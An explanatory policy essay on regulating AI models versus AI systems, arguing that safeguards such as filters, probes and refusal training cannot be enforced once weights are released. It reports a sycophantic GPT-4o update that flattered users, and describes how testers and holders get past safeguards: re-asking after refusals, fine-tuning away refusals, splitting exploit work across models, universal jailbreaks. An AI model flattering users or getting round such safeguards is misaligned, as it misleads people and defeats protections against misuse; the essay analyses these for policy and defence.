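# Regulating AI systems and regulating AI models: whether safeguards can be built into released weights

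## AI models, AI systems, release and deployment

An AI model is a large file of numbers together with the code that runs them. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models, such as a chat service, a coding assistant, or a program that screens job applicants. Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on the people who make or run models and systems. Many of these duties concern safeguards, which are measures that stop the technology from helping with, say, a cyberattack. The effect of requiring a developer to install safeguards depends heavily on whether they go into a model or a system. A company can add a filter to a chat service it runs and improve it the next day, but once it has published a model's file of numbers for anyone to download, it cannot add a filter to the copies that other people hold.

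The phrase "install reasonable safeguards" comes from a 2024 letter in which Scott Wiener, a California state senator, defended his AI safety bill, SB 1047. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) objected that a developer can install safeguards in a system but that "there is no equivalent capability for a model". Judging that objection requires knowing what a model consists of.

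### What is in a model

A model's weights, also known as parameters, are numbers. The first few weights of Llama 3 70B, a model that the American company Meta published in 2024, are 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012 and -0.0016, and the file contains about seventy billion of them. The weights do nothing until code uses them in a calculation. That code is short, under 300 lines for Llama 3 by Howard's count. It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by the weights, adds up the results, makes small changes (replacing negative numbers with zero, for example) and repeats these steps many times. The result is another list of numbers, which the software uses to pick the next word. The model's architecture is the plan for this calculation, which sets what is multiplied by what and in which order.

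Training finds useful weights, starting from random numbers. The developer's computers feed in a stretch of text, run the calculation, compare the output with the word that came next, and adjust every weight slightly to bring the output closer to that word. After an enormous number of repetitions, the result is a base model, which is good at continuing text. Because continuing text well takes a lot of knowledge, the model is also good at much else. Howard estimated in 2024 that training the base model generally takes more than 99% of the total computing time.

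Few products use a base model as it is. Developers first fine-tune it, which means training it further from its existing weights on examples of the behaviour they want. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune them too. Howard's example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answer to a question about Taiwan's status was that Taiwan "has never been a country". Other developers fine-tuned it into a version called Dolphin, using about 0.03% of the original training time, and Dolphin's answer to the same question began by describing Taiwan as a sovereign state.

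### Release and deployment

Howard proposed separate definitions for the release and deployment of a finished model. Release means "making the model weights and code available" to somebody else, free or for money. Deployment means "creating and running a system that uses the model weights and code", whether as an application or as an API, an interface through which other companies' programs send requests over the internet. SB 1047 used both terms without defining them.

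A release is complete once the model file has been transferred, while a deployment lasts as long as somebody keeps the system running. Many companies do one without the other. OpenAI deploys ChatGPT, an application, but never released the weights of GPT-4o, the model behind it when Howard wrote. A university might publish weights without running a service, in which case the deployers are whoever downloads the file and builds something with it. Deployment can also happen in layers, as when OpenAI runs an API and another firm runs its own product on top of it, or entirely inside the company that trained the model. Howard saw no safety reason to treat internal deployment differently from external deployment.

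An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model is one that people can use only over the internet, while the operator keeps the weights. Howard's "release" is slightly broader than "open-weight" because it includes selling weights to a single customer under contract. "Open-weight" is in turn broader than "open source", which the Open Source Initiative defines as also requiring information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the required information. The distinction between open-weight and open source hardly matters for safeguards, because a person needs only the weights and a way to run them to use or alter the model.

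### A chat service in pieces

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant. Its engineers have downloaded an open-weight model and attached an adapter, a small file of extra weights that they trained on the bank's own correspondence (the best-known technique for this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). When a customer types a question on the bank's website, a filter checks it for abuse. The software then places a system prompt in front of the question, a standing instruction, hidden from the customer, to be polite and give no investment advice. It also searches a database of the bank's terms and conditions and adds the passages that look relevant, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then computes a reply, and a setting called the temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Another filter checks the reply before it appears on the screen.

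Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, worked out a test for sorting parts like these. They began with a 2024 description by the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording lies behind most legal definitions of "AI system", and drew three conditions from it. A part belongs to the model if the system needs it as a core component for producing outputs, if its parameters change during training, and if those parameters usually stay fixed once the system is in use. They then shortened this to two conditions: the part must be a component of the system, and it must consist of trained parameters. Applied to the bank's assistant, the test gives roughly this:

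| Part | Trained parameters? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Model |
| Architecture | No, but the weights cannot run without it | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | Model |
| System prompt | No, it is text | System |
| Retrieval database | No, it is data | System |
| Temperature | No, it is a setting | System |
| Filter made of written rules | No | System |
| Filter made by training | Yes | System, as a separate model |
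| User interface | No | System |
| The customer's question | No, it is passing input | Neither |

Architecture fails the test as stated, but Sun and colleagues still count it as part of the model. They reason, soundly, that a model must be able to turn inputs into outputs, and that a list of numbers cannot do this without instructions for using it.

The adapter counts as part of the model, even though a different company trained it later on different data, because it adjusts the original weights and nobody uses it alone. So the bank modified the model by attaching the adapter but not by writing the system prompt, even if the prompt changed the assistant's behaviour far more. A rule that attaches duties to "modifying a model" would apply to the bank only because of the adapter.

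Filters are harder to classify. One version of the paper's test lists a trained filter as "maybe" part of the model, while a later passage treats output filters as system components. The two can be reconciled with a rule that Sun and colleagues apply elsewhere, under which trained parts form one model when they work together on a single output and cannot produce it separately. A trained filter can work without the language model, so the bank's system is most naturally read as containing two models, one of which checks the other. The paper is also inconsistent about the system prompt, which the text allows as a possible component of the system and the tables classify as only an input, but under both classifications it is outside the model.

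A legal settlement has already treated a model differently from its database. Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition that compares a photograph with a database of billions of faces collected from the web. Sun and colleagues report that the company's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database but left Clearview free to sell the recognition algorithm without it.

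Their working definitions follow from the test. For today's neural networks, an AI model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means only the exact calculation needed to run the parameters. An AI system is one or more such models, plus an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, plus the configuration that connects these and any other parts. By these definitions, a model is never a system by itself. An AI agent, which adds memory and tools to a model so that it can carry out tasks over many steps, is always a system. Legislators have often been less exact. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "AI model" to define "general-purpose AI model" but, according to the conference abstract of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, doesn't define "AI model" itself.

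Many companies also blur the distinction by selling a bundle of weights, filters and system prompt as a "model". OpenAI documented GPT-3 in a "model card" and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4; Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that card describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues hold that bundling a model with other components does not change what it is, and that a firm selling the bundle should still carry the duties of a model provider. That seems right, but when the whole bundle is called a "model", readers often cannot tell whether "the model blocked the request" refers to the weights, a filter or both.

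Some cases are hard to classify under any of these definitions. If the bank's assistant can move money through the bank's payment software, it is unclear whether that software becomes part of an AI system. The same is true of a retrieval database that another company maintains. It is also unclear how much change turns one model into another. Computing power is a poor measure of this, because a brief fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals while a long one may change little that anyone would notice. Someone could also change the calculation without changing any of the weights. Sun and colleagues do not claim to settle these questions.

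### External and built-in safeguards

Safeguards can likewise be external to the model or built into it. An external safeguard operates outside the model's weights, such as a filter, an identity check on new accounts, or a team that watches for suspicious use and closes accounts. A built-in safeguard results from how the developer trained the weights. The usual example is fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Another is keeping dangerous material out of the training text so that the model doesn't learn it.

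A safeguard is internal to a model if it is in the same weights that produce the answers. A trained filter is external because it has its own weights, and a person can run the main model without them. A bank's instruction to give no investment advice is also external. The model follows it because of its training, but the instruction is a line of text that the next operator can delete.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the cyber abilities of advanced models since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Howard's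 sentence therefore needs a correction. Developers routinely build safeguards into models, but they cannot keep control of those safeguards after release. Experiments are needed to find out how well the safeguards hold up without that control.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are months behind hosted ones, not many years, so these questions can't wait. The most recent general estimate is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a common index of ability and found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the estimate. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every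 day until somebody publishes a better open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other general measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for early 2026, and Mozilla got about 4.4 months using the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind hosted ones in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well on short cyber tasks as hosted models four months older. It got only as far as a model nearly seven months older on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer of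 these longer tests. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 a run against roughly $85 for the hosted model it matched. AISI made only limited efforts to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

A good general score does not guarantee a good cyber score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure at its release, yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, placed it significantly below the newest hosted models at cyber tasks. The latest cyber estimate is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, at a level that hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the upper end of AISI's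 range, so it does not support the idea that the cyber gap is still shrinking.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish without help, and limited access to trusted defenders. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. By September the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that it was also strong at building complete exploits autonomously, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells hosted models and has an interest in the comparison, but AISI had found much the same weakness in other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro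 occasionally refused a cyber task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

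## How safeguards work in a deployed system

In September 2026 Anthropic began offering Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. Every protection that Fable has and Mythos lacks is therefore outside the model.

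Suppose someone asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer. Security testers write exploits for the companies that hire them, and criminals write them too. The operator can step in at several points before the reply reaches the user, and at others afterwards.

### From the account to the reply

The request comes from an account, so the operator can first check who holds it. Depending on the service, the operator may know only an email address and a payment card, or may have verified the customer's employer and purpose. It can refuse to open the account, close it, or limit it to weaker models. It can also mistakenly admit an impostor or turn away a researcher who has no institution to vouch for them.

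For some requests, the identity check matters more than any later check. When Anthropic published a list of the cyber uses that Fable 5 should block, it described exploit development as dangerous but also part of ordinary security work. The difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A filter that reads only the request cannot tell a security tester from a criminal who types the same words, but an identity check can. Anthropic therefore blocks exploit writing for general users and runs verification programmes that loosen restrictions for professionals in security and the life sciences. A verified customer can still misuse the answers, and so can someone who steals their password.

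The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a model trained to score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the operator chooses the score at which to act. Running a second large model over every request can double the cost of a service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They set out to improve the activation probe, a cheaper filter that earlier researchers had found promising. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those lists. The simplest kind multiplies each list by a list of trained weights, adds up the products, and averages the totals over all the tokens in the prompt. This adds almost no computation, because the main model has to compute the activations anyway.

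Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens works badly on long prompts, where one harmful passage among thousands of harmless words hardly changes the average. Kramár and colleagues did better with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring short stretch of text. They then combined a probe with a language model. The system allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above an upper one. It sends only the requests in between to the language model, about 8% of requests in their tests. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

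Fable 5.1 has a similar arrangement. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation. The exploit request would most likely be blocked at this stage. On most interfaces, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and users are meant to see that the model has changed, according to Anthropic's help pages. Like other trained filters, a probe counts as an external safeguard, even though it uses the main model's activations.

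If a request passes the input filter, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which the operator can use to tell the model how to treat sensitive subjects. Anthropic measured how much this helps, using requests in seven languages and sixteen policy areas with the filters switched off. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The rate of harmful answers thus fell by a factor of about eleven without any change to the weights. Refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 0.34%. A company that builds a product on Anthropic's API writes its own system prompt and may leave such instructions out.

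The output filter checks the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built to run while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, the filter updates its estimate of whether the whole reply will be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off if the estimate crosses a threshold. This catches some requests whose innocent wording got them past the input filter. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people hired to attack the system, 2% succeeded against the input filter alone and 0.5% against both filters.

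An output filter can miss a reply that looks harmful only when read next to the question. Anthropic's newer filters therefore evaluate the question and the reply together. The software around a filter can also fail. During one test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply.

### How much the filters catch

Sharma and colleagues wrote rules in plain language about which chemistry topics were permitted and which were forbidden. A language model generated example conversations from the rules, and the researchers trained the two filters on these conversations. They then tested the filters on 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using disguises that did not appear in the training data. An attempt succeeded if the reply answered the question and covered at least a quarter of the topics that an unrestricted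 model would have covered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts with its training alone and 95% with the filters. On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

An earlier prototype was much stricter. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and about 183 people seriously tried, for more than 3,000 hours in total by the company's estimate. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The human test results and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and the usable system had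 been tested only against automated attempts.

The prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on these because making a weapon takes many steps. They imagined an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a filter that misses some requests can still be worth having.

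*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the second generation, which needs less computation and refuses fewer harmless queries. Judging question and reply together cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%, so Anthropic added a probe that lets most traffic skip this check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of real use, with roughly 1% added computation. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

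These are a company's measurements of its own product, and other evidence is less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. Anthropic added that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before they are used at scale.

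Because filters sometimes miss dangerous content, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin". Much of the burden fell on customers doing legitimate scientific work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its launch safeguards in place.

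### Reviewing the whole account

When real attempts are rare, most of the alarms from even a good filter are false. Suppose that 100 conversations in every million are attempts to learn how to make a chemical weapon, and that a filter performs as Anthropic's first-generation filter did in the automated test. It would block 95 of the attempts, along with about 3,800 harmless conversations. If an operator closed accounts after a single alarm, about 40 innocent customers would lose their accounts for every person who had made a real attempt.

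The account's history makes the judgement much easier. If false alarms fell at random, only about six in 100,000 harmless users would set off three or more in twenty conversations, so a cluster of alarms would be strong evidence of misuse. Some harmless users set off the filter more often than others, and a chemistry teacher may do so every week. But a reviewer can read the conversations and see that the teacher is preparing lessons, or look up the customer's verified employer.

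The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for this kind of review in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A filter has to judge each query as it arrives, whereas an analyst can take time to review an account that may have made hundreds. The analyst may also know how the output was used. If text from the account appears in a disinformation campaign on social media, the intent is much clearer than it was in the original requests. They added that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some people from trying.

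Reviewing accounts also helps detect harmful projects split into many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic reported that outside testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, they got help from it through requests that its policy allowed individually. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, each time after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. A filter that checks one exchange at a time is likely to miss this. A reviewer who sees the whole history has a better chance of noticing it, but not if the attacker uses several accounts or does part of the work with another company's model.

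All of this requires the operator to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode earlier agreements not to store some business customers' traffic. Many companies want such agreements because their requests contain trade secrets or patients' records. By September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic was offering business customers new safeguards that it said could protect data as effectively as a no-storage policy would, while still letting the company police malicious use.

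An operator that keeps records may not review them, or may review them carelessly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. The filter evaluations of 2025 and 2026 do not provide this evidence, since they count blocked requests and not the abusive accounts an operator finds or misses. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that anyone who hosts a model for others, whether its weights are open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

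### Patching and withdrawal

An operator can also repair a system after launch. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind the biology filter to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data from them and retrained the filter, and customers did not need to install anything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

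Sometimes the fault in a deployed system is in the model's weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company traced the fault to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

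OpenAI had tested the update before launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the automated evaluations looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but left the faulty weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The pre-launch tests had missed the fault, but the faulty version was in general use for only a few days because OpenAI held the only copies in use.

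An operator can also withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic temporarily did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. All these powers depend on the operator not releasing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of that model but could not replace the copies others already had.

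## Why released weights cannot enforce restrictions

Howard writes of safeguards that "there is no equivalent capability for a model". This claim is strongest if it refers to what a developer can still enforce after releasing the weights. Running a model requires very little, and a person who has what they need never has to go back to the developer.

### Running a model without its filters

A model's output depends on the input and the weights. Write the input as x, the weights as w and the calculation in the model's code as f. The output is then

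y = f(x, w)

An operator who wants to filter requests adds another program, g, and computes f(x, w) only if the result of g(x) is acceptable. Customers of a hosted service can only reach f through g, because both run on the operator's computers. But anyone who has downloaded w and the code for f can compute f(x, w) directly. Nothing in f refers to g, so they have no filter to bypass, and they may not know that the developer recommends one.

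OpenAI's open releases have this form. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-120b as one download and gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models built to check text, as another. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the deployer supplies the safety policy and the safeguard model applies it while the system runs. A company can download both and connect them, or download gpt-oss-120b alone and run it without the check.

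A developer could write the check into f, so that the code won't run without the filter. But the code is a plain text file, so the holder can delete the check or use different code. Free programs such as Ollama already run many open-weight models on ordinary computers.

Trained refusals are a different matter, because they are in w, and the holder can't simply leave them out. But the holder can fine-tune the model, which adds a change, Δ, to the weights:

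w′ = w + Δ

The holder then runs f(x, w′). Producing w′ takes the old weights, some examples of the desired behaviour and some computing power, and the holder can do it without the developer's permission or knowledge. Howard concluded that nobody can restrict a person's ability to fine-tune a released model, or confine a release to a particular group, because anyone who receives the files can copy them. Some training methods make a useful Δ harder to find, but the holder can still look for one.

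### What the developer gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for setting access to a model according to its capabilities, lists the powers a developer has over a model it hosts, from monitoring use to discontinuing the model. When somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. It keeps them over any service it hosts, but a criminal who has the weights has no reason to use that service.

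Casper and colleagues describe the same losses in terms of risk management. They consider filters well worth publishing alongside weights, even though anyone who has the weights can trivially disable them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their view has some authority because Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, co-wrote the framework. They say that a filter the holder can switch off still prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated misuse and gives other companies a base for their own protections. A bank can use the free filter to keep its chat assistant well behaved, but the filter won't stop a fraudster who switches it off.

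Holders can also retrain the model to change its behaviour. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most users of such models did not modify them themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people without those skills to download. The difficulty of removing safeguards therefore does not limit how many people can use the modified model.

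Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so the bank's engineers might weaken them unintentionally while training the model to write in the bank's style.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) objects that hosted models have the same weakness wherever the operator lets customers fine-tune them. Researchers have removed safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so Gomes argues that a ban on releasing weights would not solve the underlying problem. The weakness is the same, but the operator of a fine-tuning service receives the customer's training examples, can test the modified model before anyone uses it, and can delete it afterwards. A developer who releases weights has none of these controls, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them in private.

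A developer can't recall copies either. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. If a researcher discovered that gpt-oss-120b gives dangerous help that OpenAI's tests had missed, the people who most wanted that help would have the most reason to keep the old weights, even after OpenAI published corrected ones. Many honest companies might keep them too, because replacing a model in a working product takes effort. Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the companies using it choose to install it, so a flaw in one popular model can persist in many products.

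OpenAI called this document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems that use the model. The document tells them that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

The developer also cannot monitor use. A hosted service can catch persistent abusers by reviewing their accounts, but running a downloaded model doesn't require an account. The developer may know how often people downloaded the model, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, modified versions that people post publicly, and shared reports of incidents. They concede that this evidence doesn't fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

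Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware, so many users rent access from a company that hosts the model. That company can check identities and watch for misuse, as the developer would on its own service. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and downstream deployers as the main remaining points of control. Users with enough hardware can run the model themselves and avoid the hosting company's checks.

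Since a developer loses its powers over a model once it releases the weights, it can benefit from releasing the model in stages. In 2026, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access over the internet, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. It could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights. The delay gave Z.AI time to learn about the model, but the tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that it did not make the safeguards durable.

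### What Dolphin cost

By Howard's figure, fine-tuning Qwen2 72B into Dolphin 2.9.2 took about 0.03% of the original training time. For a hypothetical model that took 100 days and cost $100 million to train, the same share would be about 43 minutes and $30,000. Changing how a model behaves can therefore take far less time and money than training it in the first place.

Qwen, the Chinese team behind the model Dolphin was built on, released a base model and a fine-tuned chat model in each size. It advised against using the base model as it was to generate text, and suggested further training instead. Dolphin's makers started from the base model, so they had no Qwen tuning to undo. Dolphin is therefore not quite an example of people stripping out a developer's restrictions, though it is often taken as one. Qwen's answer about Taiwan came from the chat model, so the two conflicting answers came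 from separate tunings of the same base model.

The example therefore shows how cheaply a developer can set a model's behaviour, but not how hard it is to remove a safeguard that has already been trained in. To measure that, an experimenter would have to start from the chat model and test it before and after trying to remove the safeguard.

If a developer publishes the base model alongside the chat model, a person who wants to avoid the chat model's refusals can start from the base model, which was never trained to refuse. The only remaining protections would be those already in the base model, such as gaps in its knowledge where the developer left dangerous material out of the training text.

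The page for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B* describes the model as "uncensored" and warns that it will comply even with unethical requests. Cognitive Computations leaves safeguards to the deployer, advising anyone who offers the model as a service to "implement your own alignment layer" first.

Howard wrote that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can entirely change the behaviour of any model. That was an overstatement for the largest models, and it is a bigger one now that open-weight models have grown. Tse and colleagues think the direct risk comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and running the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what training does, but for a very large model that can still be more than an individual can afford. A company, a government or a large criminal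 group could easily afford it, and any of them could publish the modified model.

### Licences

Many developers release weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. The licence gives the developer grounds to sue a holder who breaks it, but the model runs the same way whether or not the holder complies.

Most licences for open models don't restrict harmful uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models carried permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Open Source Initiative's rules prohibit discrimination against any field of activity, so a licence it approves cannot ban weapons research, for example. Another 17.8% had custom licences that include an acceptable-use policy, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had their own separate policy.

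When a model's licence restricts its use, the restrictions tend to disappear as people modify and republish the model. A derivative model inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but it carries the parent's licence terms only if someone restates them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often the terms are passed on. They examined 2.14 million repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions in their licences, and traced 133,812 descendants of these models through up to ten rounds of modification.

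The fitted share of descendants that still showed any restriction halved about every 1.31 rounds, falling to about 59% after one round and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also found that by the seventh round, public information was enough to determine the restrictions on only 9% of descendants. Software packages on PyPI, a library of Python code, showed no comparable decline. Developers explicitly declare, in machine-readable form, which other packages each one depends on.

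A missing licence notice doesn't cancel the original terms, so these figures measure how often notices are missing, not how often the terms are violated. But a company three steps down the chain can hardly follow terms it has never seen.

Licence terms are lost most often when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers had dropped restrictive clauses and put the work under a permissive licence. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict uses, survived that step only 0.4% of the time. An application's own code may lawfully have a different licence as long as the project also passes on the model's terms, but Jewitt and colleagues hardly ever found those terms in the projects' licence and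 notice files.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) recommends that rights holders who need compliance add something stronger than a label, such as a contract or gated access, where people must apply before they can download. These measures give the developer the first recipient's name and signature, which an anonymous download doesn't, but they can't stop that recipient from passing a copy to someone who hasn't signed anything.

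A large company with a reputation and a legal department will usually take a licence's terms seriously, but a foreign army probably won't. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it. Howard conceded that his preferred solution, regulating systems, has the same limit. Another developer can always remove the safeguards from open-source software, so such rules "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". Unlike a licence, a law is backed by police and courts, but neither changes what the holder's computer can do.

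### Encrypted weights and locked chips

The most serious counter-proposal is to enforce the restriction through encryption or hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme called model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. The weights then work only in an authorised environment, and only after an oversight body has granted a key. The scheme could require several parties to agree before releasing the key. Researchers could still train and test a model, but a thief who copied the file could not use it.

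The chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so encryption protects them only if the computer's owner can't read them at that moment. If anyone extracts the decrypted weights even once, they can publish them and run the model on any sufficiently powerful machine, leaving the developer in the same position as after an ordinary release.

Secure enclaves are meant to prevent this. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Gomes, who favours this approach, reports that most existing enclaves are in general-purpose processors rather than in the graphics chips that run large models. In one test of DeepSeek models, the graphics chips were on average twelve times as fast. Another study found that data still travelled unencrypted between the two kinds of chip. Gomes concludes that enclaves can work for small models today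 but not yet for the largest.

Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, had the more modest aim of protecting companies' trade secrets by making a stolen model inconvenient to use on other hardware. They adapted models to work properly only on particular hardware, for example by tying the calculation to the number of clock cycles a chip takes for arithmetic. They accepted that a thief willing to adjust the model heavily might still succeed.

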